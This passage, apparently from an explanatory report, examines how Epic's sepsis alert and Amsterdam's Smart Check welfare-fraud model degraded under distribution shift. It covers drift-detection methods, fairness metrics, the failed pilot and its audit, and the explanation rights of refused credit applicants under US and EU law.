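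The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published figures on the model's accuracy during those weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

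If every patient who stayed away had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The remaining patients must therefore have set off more alerts than before. But they were also sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The counts are consistent with both a covariate shift, in which patients are more severely ill, and the concept shift that Finlayson and colleagues describe.

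The hospital did not need to settle this before acting. Pausing an alert is easy to reverse, and on the 2019 figures it would do little harm. Ewert waited eighteen years for the prison service to act on credible doubts about its tools, while Michigan's nurses waited a few weeks. One difference is that the nurses had to deal with the false alarms and could complain to a committee with the power to stop the alerts. They would have found the opposite fault much harder to notice. If the pandemic had lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, there would have been fewer alerts and probably fewer complaints.

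Finlayson and colleagues propose a checklist that relies less on such complaints. Hospitals use it to look for changes in technology, such as a records software update that alters the definition of a variable; in the population, such as a merger that brings in rural patients; and in behaviour. For example, documented diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably when hospitals received more money for treating it than for other conditions. Staff can watch for events like these without statistics, provided someone tells the committee about them.

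### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which combines many decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The study set the threshold separately at each site so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

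| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | .82 | .85 | .90 | .92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the first at all four hospital systems. The first version's AUC ranged from .65 to .84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. However, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth, so a hospital can learn very little from a threshold that works at another.

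On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, so they left out patients who had met the sepsis criteria by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Even the AUC depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient or each prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not fine-tuned the new version. Using each patient's highest score, they got an AUC of .86. But this method counts only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the whole stay for everyone else, so it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. When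 they instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUC was .62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to .53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because an early false alarm mutes a later alert that would have been correct. If so, a hospital can ruin a tolerable model by changing a display setting, even if its patients and the formula stay the same.

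The 2021 findings remain relevant despite these results. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same pattern across Epic's prediction models, which scored lower and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

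### Watching the inputs

A validation study takes months, and a hospital wants to know sooner whether its sepsis alert is failing. The quickest check compares the patients coming in now with those in the data used to test the model. A *two-sample test* does this for a feature such as temperature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, plots the share of patients below each temperature in both groups and finds the largest gap between the two curves. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same population.

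Hospitals can apply such tests to the model's output too. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 15% two weeks after the first Covid-19 case, so a routine test would probably have detected the change before Michigan paused the alerts. But with thousands of patients, these tests also detect differences too small to matter. The second version of Epic's model uses 66 features, and testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about three false alarms every time, even if nothing had changed.

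A shift in a feature can also come from the records rather than the patients. If recorded temperatures fall, fewer patients may have a fever, or a data feed may have failed and the software may be filling gaps with a default value. Retraining the model might be right in the first case, but in the second the hospital needs to repair the feed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for distinguishing the two cases.

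Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users really listen less, more of them will cancel. If a fault records active users as having listened to nothing, the data look much the same, but cancellations will not rise. Existing methods for estimating accuracy without outcomes assume one cause or the other. *Importance weighting* takes older cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current cases. When users' behaviour had changed, its estimate of the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01. When the data were faulty, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

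Leest and colleagues' method also starts with older cases whose outcomes are known, then reproduces each current problem in them. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, the program deletes that share of ages from the old data and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault has not affected. Running the model on the altered data gives an estimate of its present accuracy, and running it again with one fault repaired gives an estimate of how much that repair would improve accuracy.

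The researchers tested their new method on fifteen real datasets, including loan defaults and taxi journeys, into which they introduced faults such as missing fields and outdated records. With missing data in the streaming example, estimates that assumed the old accuracy still held were off by 13.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 4.9 points with importance weighting and 3.0 with the new method. For loan defaults with missing data, however, the new method gave a slightly less accurate estimate of the F1 score than assuming that nothing had changed would have.

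The main tests favoured the method because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. The method also assumes that older cases with the same unaffected features have the same outcomes as current ones. In a trial covering twelve weeks of streaming data, it missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week eight, when the rate of cancellations nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the added faults. A hospital could use the method to check whether a broken data feed affects its model's performance, but the method would be poor at showing the effect of a new disease.

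### Watching the explanations

*Explanation shift* is a change in how the model arrives at its scores. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) measure it with Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. If a patient's score is 12 points above average, temperature might contribute 7 points and heart rate 5. In general, the contributions Sⱼ add up to this difference, Σ Sⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

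The detector calculates these contributions for a set of older cases and a set of new ones. It then trains a second, simple model to tell from the contributions alone which set a case belongs to. If the second model's AUC is close to .50, the features are affecting predictions as they did before. If it is clearly higher, the second model's weights indicate which features' effects have changed. A feature that the original model ignores always contributes zero, so changes in it do not raise an alarm.

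In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues generated 50,000 old and 50,000 new cases with two features. Each feature had the same distribution in both sets, but the correlation between the two rose from 0 to 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features did not detect the change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but with 50,000 cases a simple check of the correlation would also have found the change. The detector is more useful when there are dozens of features and nobody knows which combination to check.

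### Two hospitals with the same patients on paper

None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift. Two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 patients and a model that issues an alert for every patient with a fever. In Hospital A, most fevers have ordinary causes and some come from bacterial sepsis. In Hospital B, a new virus causes most of the fevers.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
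| Patients with fever, all with an alert | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 90 | 15 |
| Patients without fever, none with an alert | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 14 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 5% |

P(x) is the same in both worlds because 30% of patients have a fever in each. The model is also the same, so the scores, the number of alerts and the Shapley values are identical. Any test that uses only the inputs and the model will therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time in World A, it will also raise an alarm 5% of the time in World B, where five in six of the formerly correct alerts are now wrong. A more sophisticated test would not help, because the data it uses contain no information that distinguishes the two worlds. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge theorems showing that a model's decline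 cannot be predicted in general, and they do not claim to overcome this limit.

A new disease usually changes both parts at once, as Covid-19 did when it filled hospitals with a different mix of patients. Input monitoring detects only the new mix, but someone who investigates the warning may find that the link has changed too.

### Watching the errors

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can monitor errors directly. If it ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. *Sequential tests* account for repeated checking by accumulating evidence. One common method, the CUSUM chart, keeps a running total that starts at zero and never falls below it. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, the hospital adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for each error and subtracts ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 for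 each correct prediction.

While the error rate is 10%, the total keeps drifting back to zero. At 20%, the total rises by about 0.044 per case on average. With an alarm level of 4, the hospital would detect the higher error rate after fewer than 100 cases on average and would get a false alarm less than once in a thousand cases. If the hospital is monitoring missed sepsis, only patients with sepsis count as cases. Michigan had about 56 a week in 2019, so it could detect the change in roughly two weeks, while a small hospital with two a week would need most of a year.

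### Treatment changes the evidence

Even when outcomes are known quickly, they can mislead, because staff act on the alerts. For example, the system might flag 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without extra attention. If the alerts lead doctors to give early antibiotics, and these prevent sepsis in 10 of the 30, the records will show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The positive predictive value will appear to have fallen from 30% to 20% because the 10 cases the alerts helped prevent are counted as false alerts.

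The error can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study of four health systems used Sepsis-3, a standard definition that requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from records showing that a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason and an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient now meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspects or treats does not appear in the figures.

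Wong and colleagues recognise that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They answer that the sepsis rate at each site did not change after the new version was introduced, and that staff were already used to alerts from the old one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the overall rate would also stay the same if alerts prevented some cases and led to a similar number of extra cases being recorded.

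Running a model silently avoids the problem, because staff cannot react to scores they do not see. The Boston hospitals did this before they introduced the new version. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could also withhold a random sample of alerts and compare outcomes, but some of the withheld alerts might be correct.

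### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

A hospital that finds a shift may want the provider to retrain the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with its application for the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without another application.

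FDA guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with the performance that the new version must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the risks will be controlled

A plan for a hypothetical sepsis model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on each hospital's records, provided that the new version still flags at least 60% of sepsis cases in a local test. The manufacturer could not use the plan to extend a model for adults to newborn babies, since that would change what the FDA had approved the device for. Changes of that kind need a new review, and changes to the plan itself generally do too. European law has a similar exemption for changes that a provider has planned in advance.

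Such a plan covers changes to the model, and there were none to review in April 2020, when the patients changed but Epic's formula stayed the same. A plan could still speed up the response by specifying when the manufacturer will retrain the model and on which data. The local test is the plan's weak point, because treatment prompted by the old version affects the outcomes used to judge the new one.

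Many tools never go through this process. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that hospitals could use Epic's model without any prior FDA review, and that nobody was required to report cases of poor care caused by faulty AI to a central body. In the 24-hospital study, Wong and colleagues treat health systems as responsible for quickly assessing the alerts they use and disabling them if necessary.

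### What a detected shift proves about one patient

A patient in World B who received antibiotics after an alert can point out that only 5% of such alerts were right. This is good evidence that the hospital should not have relied on the alert. But doctors can also test her blood, and the result is much better evidence of whether she had a bacterial infection than the record of other people's alerts. This makes her better off than the refused loan applicant, who never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

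A patient with sepsis who had no alert is in a harder position. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, the lack of an alert was normatively wrong because she had sepsis, but it was epistemically wrong only if her temperature, blood pressure and other features warranted an alert at the time. An overall sensitivity of 33% does not show whether hers did. She would also have to show that an alert would have led to earlier treatment, and in the 2021 study most of the flagged patients with sepsis had received antibiotics in time anyway. By then there is no decision left to revoke, so she can only seek an explanation, an apology or compensation.

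Evidence of a shift is more useful for questioning the hospital's conduct. If nurses had reported the problem on Monday and the hospital didn't pause the alert until Friday, it would have to justify the four-day delay. Those dates could support a claim that it acted too slowly, even if nobody could say what a particular patient's score should have been.

But the patient has to know there was a score. It appears on a clinician's screen, and the patient may go home without hearing of it. American patients have a legal right to copies of records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, but a patient would need a reason to ask for her scores, and some hospitals might not treat a number recalculated every 15 minutes as part of those records. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist assigns reporting problems to clinicians and monitoring to a committee, with no role for patients.

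Therefore, only the hospital can start a review for most of the people affected. When it pauses an alert, it could reopen cases from the weeks before, look for patients whose treatment depended on the score, and tell them. Neither account of Michigan's pause describes such a review.

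## Amsterdam's welfare check, which passed its fairness test and failed its pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam's city government ran a pilot of Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city had found bias in an early version, corrected it and tested the result before the pilot began. On new applications, the model flagged too many people and its errors fell on different groups than before, so the city abandoned it. The city made this decision after counting the model's errors, whereas Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alert because nurses complained.

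### Fifteen features and one threshold

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits became public. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

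Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find more errors among those it sent. The city hoped this would save €2.4 million a year.

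The model was an *explainable boosting machine*. In its basic form, this kind of model learns a separate curve for each feature, uses the curves to assign points, and adds them up: z = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅). The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Staff can see how many points an applicant got for each feature. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that Smart Check had 15 features and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

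Smart Check's features included past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age, gender or nationality. But its designers knew that features that look neutral can still be more common in one group than another.

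The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in general. The training data therefore came mostly from people already considered suspicious, while the model would have to screen every applicant.

### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

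A false positive here is a person whom the model flags although nothing in the application warrants an investigation. The *false positive share* is the number of false positives in a group divided by everyone in that group. The *false positive rate* divides the same number only by the people who did not warrant investigation. The *false discovery rate* divides it by the people the model flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the model, gives these figures for the first version:

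| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Whether the model was worse for Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. It wrongly flagged about 18 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, compared with about 14 of every 100 Dutch ones, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

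The city chose the false positive share. Officials had considered how an investigation affects someone who has made no mistake, and they wanted that burden to fall equally on every group, which is a defensible aim for a city deciding whose homes its staff will visit. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not warrant investigation, so it changes with the base rate even if the model treats each kind of applicant exactly as before.

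### How the city corrected the first model

In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

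The data scientists responded by *reweighting* the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. They gave more weight to Western cases that staff had labelled worth investigating and less to Western cases that staff had cleared. They did the reverse for non-Western cases. In an invented dataset with 1,000 cases from each group, a common way of choosing the weights would work like this:

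| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 500 | 1.10 | 550 |
| Western, cleared | 500 | 0.90 | 450 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.92 | 550 |
| Non-Western, cleared | 400 | 1.13 | 450 |

Before reweighting, a training program can improve its predictions by giving extra points for features common among non-Western applicants. After reweighting, 55% of each group counts as worth investigating, so using those features as a substitute for nationality does little to improve the predictions.

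In the city's tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the city had tried to correct only nationality bias. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which already disadvantaged the parents, widened. So did the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

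When the share of cases that warrant investigation truly differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the point when it describes such trade-offs between measures as mathematically guaranteed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that a model that treats migrants fairly on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases are hard to detect. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, had already sent a letter in March 2022 calling for an end to the experiment. The council argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Others the city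 consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project.

### When the pilot ran and what it found

Published accounts disagree about when the pilot ran. The city originally planned to start in March 2023. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, with an end date of September. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register entry still refers to the end of the pilot as being in the future, so April to July was probably the plan, and June to August is the better date for the pilot itself.

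Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot, according to both Lighthouse Reports' methodology and the Pulitzer Center article. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the decision in the autumn of 2024, but also says it came nearly a year after the newsroom's reporting began in 2023. The 2024 date is almost certainly a slip.

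The model scored nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

It is unclear how closely staff checked the model's choices. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening. These accounts may both be true. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and the staff who handled the rest could still refer one to the investigators. These checks were a safeguard for applicants, but not a second,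 independent screening of every case, so the city could not know how caseworkers would have treated the same 1,600 applications.

### What a score of 0.56 meant

A difference in base rates explains the excess flags. If half the training cases were worth investigating and the model's scores were accurate on them, a case that scored 0.56 had a 56% probability of being worth investigating. Far fewer ordinary applicants are worth investigating, so the same score should correspond to a much lower probability for them.

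Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. If only the base rate changes, from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

At a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The odds for the base rate itself fall from 1 at 50% to 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, at 7%. Adjusting the score for this change gives odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only applicants with a probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

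This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The scores matched the true probabilities in the training data.
- Exactly half the training cases were worth investigating. The real share was somewhat higher, which would make the corrected probability lower still.
- Seven per cent of applicants were worth investigating. That is the share of recipients whom caseworkers flagged, and they made mistakes in both directions.
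- The shift was a pure label shift.

On the last assumption, the first model's figures imply that it caught 44% of the Dutch cases worth investigating and 59% of the non-Dutch ones. With a base rate of 7% and the same false positive rates, it would flag 27% of Dutch applicants and 45% of non-Dutch ones, and only about one flag in ten would be right.

The pilot was probably not that bad. Lighthouse Reports says the likelihood of finding applications worth investigating barely changed from the caseworkers' screening. If that means the share of flagged applications that were worth investigating, a fall to one in ten seems unlikely, so either more than 7% of applicants were worth investigating or other things changed too. Lighthouse Reports still attributes the excess to a threshold that was too low, and thinks the city could easily have raised it.

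### Why the bias changed direction

A change in the base rate cannot easily explain why the errors moved to Dutch applicants. Correcting for such a change multiplies every applicant's odds by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The correction does affect the false positive share, but in the wrong direction.

The first model's figures imply that 53% of the Dutch cases and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not warrant investigation. If the city equalised the two groups' false positive shares on cases like these, the non-Dutch false positive rate must have been 1.31 times the Dutch one, because 0.40 × 1.31 is about 0.53. If 93% of both groups do not warrant investigation in practice, that difference in rates makes non-Dutch applicants 31% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model would have passed its fairness test and then become unfair to the group the city had tried to protect,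 without any change in how it scored people.

The pilot showed the reverse. If 7% of Dutch applicants are worth investigating, base rates alone could produce that result only if more than 29% of non-Dutch applicants were also worth investigating, and nothing suggests a difference that large.

A covariate or concept shift is more plausible. Caseworkers had already screened the training cases, which may have distorted the link between background and outcome. Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and find problems in 47 cases, but investigate only 50 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, on stronger suspicion, and find problems in 30. A model trained on these investigations would rate non-Dutch cases as riskier, at 60% against 47%. Among all applicants, known problems are more common in the Dutch group, at 4.7% against 3%. Reweighting can balance the two groups in the training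 data but cannot show what caseworkers would have found among the people they never investigated.

The staff who judged whether flags were wrong may also have affected the result. They counted a flag as wrong if they decided that the application did not warrant investigation, but they had no precise standard for deciding this. Caseworkers had previously also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. If staff judged these applicants' cases more leniently once they looked closely, they would count flags on them as errors more often, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them.

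The difference could also be due to chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% higher rate among women would run from 2% lower to 52% higher, so chance could produce a difference of that size. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the interval would run from 6% to 40% higher, and chance would be a poor explanation.

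The earlier fairness test had the same problem. If the city had set aside a fifth of its 3,400 cases for testing, it would have had 680, or 340 in each of two equal groups. With false positive shares of about 15%, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is more than five percentage points either way, which is larger than the four-point gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that had prompted the correction. A test of that size could not have established that the reweighted model was fair, so some of the apparent reversal may be noise in the two measurements.

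Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 6,400 applications, enough to halve the margin of error, but it would also have exposed thousands more people to a model that might be discriminating against them. The city could have avoided this by scoring applications without showing anyone the scores, as the Boston hospitals did with their sepsis model, and having staff investigate a random sample of applicants to learn the outcomes. De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Because the city had the burden of showing that it was not, uncertainty about the cause did not justify continuing to use the model.

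### An audit of data the auditors could not see

Lighthouse Reports had asked the city for code and documents in January 2023. Amsterdam supplied them at once, unlike other authorities the newsroom had dealt with. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the two sides agreed on what Lighthouse Reports calls a remote access regime. The journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back only totals.

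These totals counted correct and incorrect flags by gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits, among other categories. They covered the training and test data, the 2021–22 applications and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. The audit confirmed the bias the city had found and revealed one it had missed, which was that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. A city spokesperson later said that the city's own analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

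This kind of audit depends on the city's honesty, because the city could have returned invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the totals largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. The auditors also cannot answer de Zwart's question about migrant women from counts for one characteristic at a time. They could request a table that combines gender and nationality, but the smaller the group, the less its figures would show.

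The audit also exposed poor record-keeping. City staff could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. Their new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same. The lost split is the more serious problem, because if the new test set includes cases the model was trained on, the model will look better than it is. The city could have prevented this by saving a list of the case numbers in each set.

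The public register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists it as out of use. But the entry still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model is better than a staff member at identifying applications worth investigating and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot's results contradict the first claim and undermine the second.

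### What an applicant could contest

A Dutch woman whom investigators visited in July 2023 and then cleared had no refusal to appeal, so her complaint would be about the investigation itself. As with the refused loan, an explanation of her score would not have shown that a score of 0.56 might mean a 9% probability, or that people like her were receiving a disproportionate share of wrongful flags.

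Complaints to the city did little to reveal such patterns. A draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, counts 301 complaints about how the welfare department treated people in the three years to 2023. Since 2020, staff had used the word "discrimination" when describing only four complaints. Nobody can tell from her own case that the city investigates women without cause more often than men.

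Dutch lawyers disagree about whether choosing someone for an extra check is itself a decision that data protection law restricts. European law generally bans decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect a person, unless legislation allows them. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the state's lawyers advised in March 2024 that such a selection probably falls under the ban. In October, the data protection authority took the opposite view, on conditions that include regular checks for discrimination and meaningful human involvement before there are any consequences. Çapkurt finds parts of the authority's reasoning hard to accept. An applicant could challenge the flag itself under the state lawyers' view, but the authority's view lets the city avoid the ban by having someone review the flag properly.

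### Should a model choose at all?

De Zwart thought the project was wrong, however well the city carried it out. He considers citizens' future behaviour fundamentally unpredictable, and he questioned whether a government may judge it from data on their past behaviour. Amnesty International (2023) argues that experience shows such systems are almost impossible to build without bias or discrimination.

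Wang and colleagues make the more general case in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which examined eight systems that predict people's futures and found the same faults in each. Developers train these systems on people who differ from those the systems will decide about, and they measure something easier to record than what they care about. Because redesigning a system does not easily remove these faults, Wang and colleagues argue for a presumption against such systems. Smart Check falls slightly outside their definition, because it estimated whether an existing application contained problems, not what the applicant would do later. That answers part of de Zwart's objection, since investigators can check an existing application now, which they cannot do with a prediction of future behaviour. But Smart Check plainly had both faults, because it was trained on people already under investigation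 and on a label that staff applied inconsistently.

The main reply is that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city stopped the pilot, it chose to return to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, sees a double standard, because nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city had likewise argued to its audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce human bias, in a letter dated a few weeks before it ended the pilot (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

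The city has promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' work but has repeatedly postponed it. Still, to justify replacing one biased process with another, the city needed the new one to be fairer or more accurate, and the pilot did not show that it was either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, opposed the model even though she accepted that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

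The city also had alternatives to both the model and the caseworkers. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which spread the burden equally. Random selection would also spread it equally, with far fewer visits. But if only 7% of applications are worth investigating, 93 of every 100 people chosen at random would be investigated needlessly, while caseworkers are wrong a little more than half the time. De Zwart proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The same shifts could make that model inaccurate, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than an unannounced visit from an investigator.

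## Refused credit: explanations, advice and the right to contest

Unlike the people Amsterdam investigated, a refused loan applicant has a decision to appeal, and the law in both the United States and the European Union entitles her to some explanation. But these rights mainly show her how the lender reached its decision, which does little to help the applicant on short contracts. In that hypothetical case, the lender's model still estimates her default risk at 14%, above the lender's 10% threshold, although her true risk fell to 6% when her trade recovered.

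### The reasons an American lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an *adverse-action notice*. The notice must include either the main reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. But the official commentary on the regulation allows it to name a factor without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

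Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose which factors to list in several ways. One is to compare her points for each factor with the average for all applicants and list the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she gets 20 points for employment, where the average is 30, and 12 for the age of her bank account, where the average is 18. Employment comes first on her notice. If many more people on short contracts then apply and the average for employment falls to 24, the age of her account comes first. Neither she nor the model has changed, so a covariate shift can change the stated reasons without changing the decision. The recovery in her trade, by contrast, makes the refusal wrong but leaves the notice unchanged.

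In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, wrote that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by claiming that its model is too opaque to explain. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and a circular gives an applicant only weak support in any case. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circular.

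If the lender used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. That would help if the report listed someone else's debts, but her report is accurate.

### What European law adds

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a copy of her personal data and, for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. A lender may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on contract or consent, she can also obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

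Lenders often buy their scores from a credit agency. For years, when a refused applicant asked for an explanation, the agency could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant can therefore take her complaint to the agency, which has the model. But the agency may not know the lender's threshold, and she needs both the model and the threshold to show that the lender should have accepted her.

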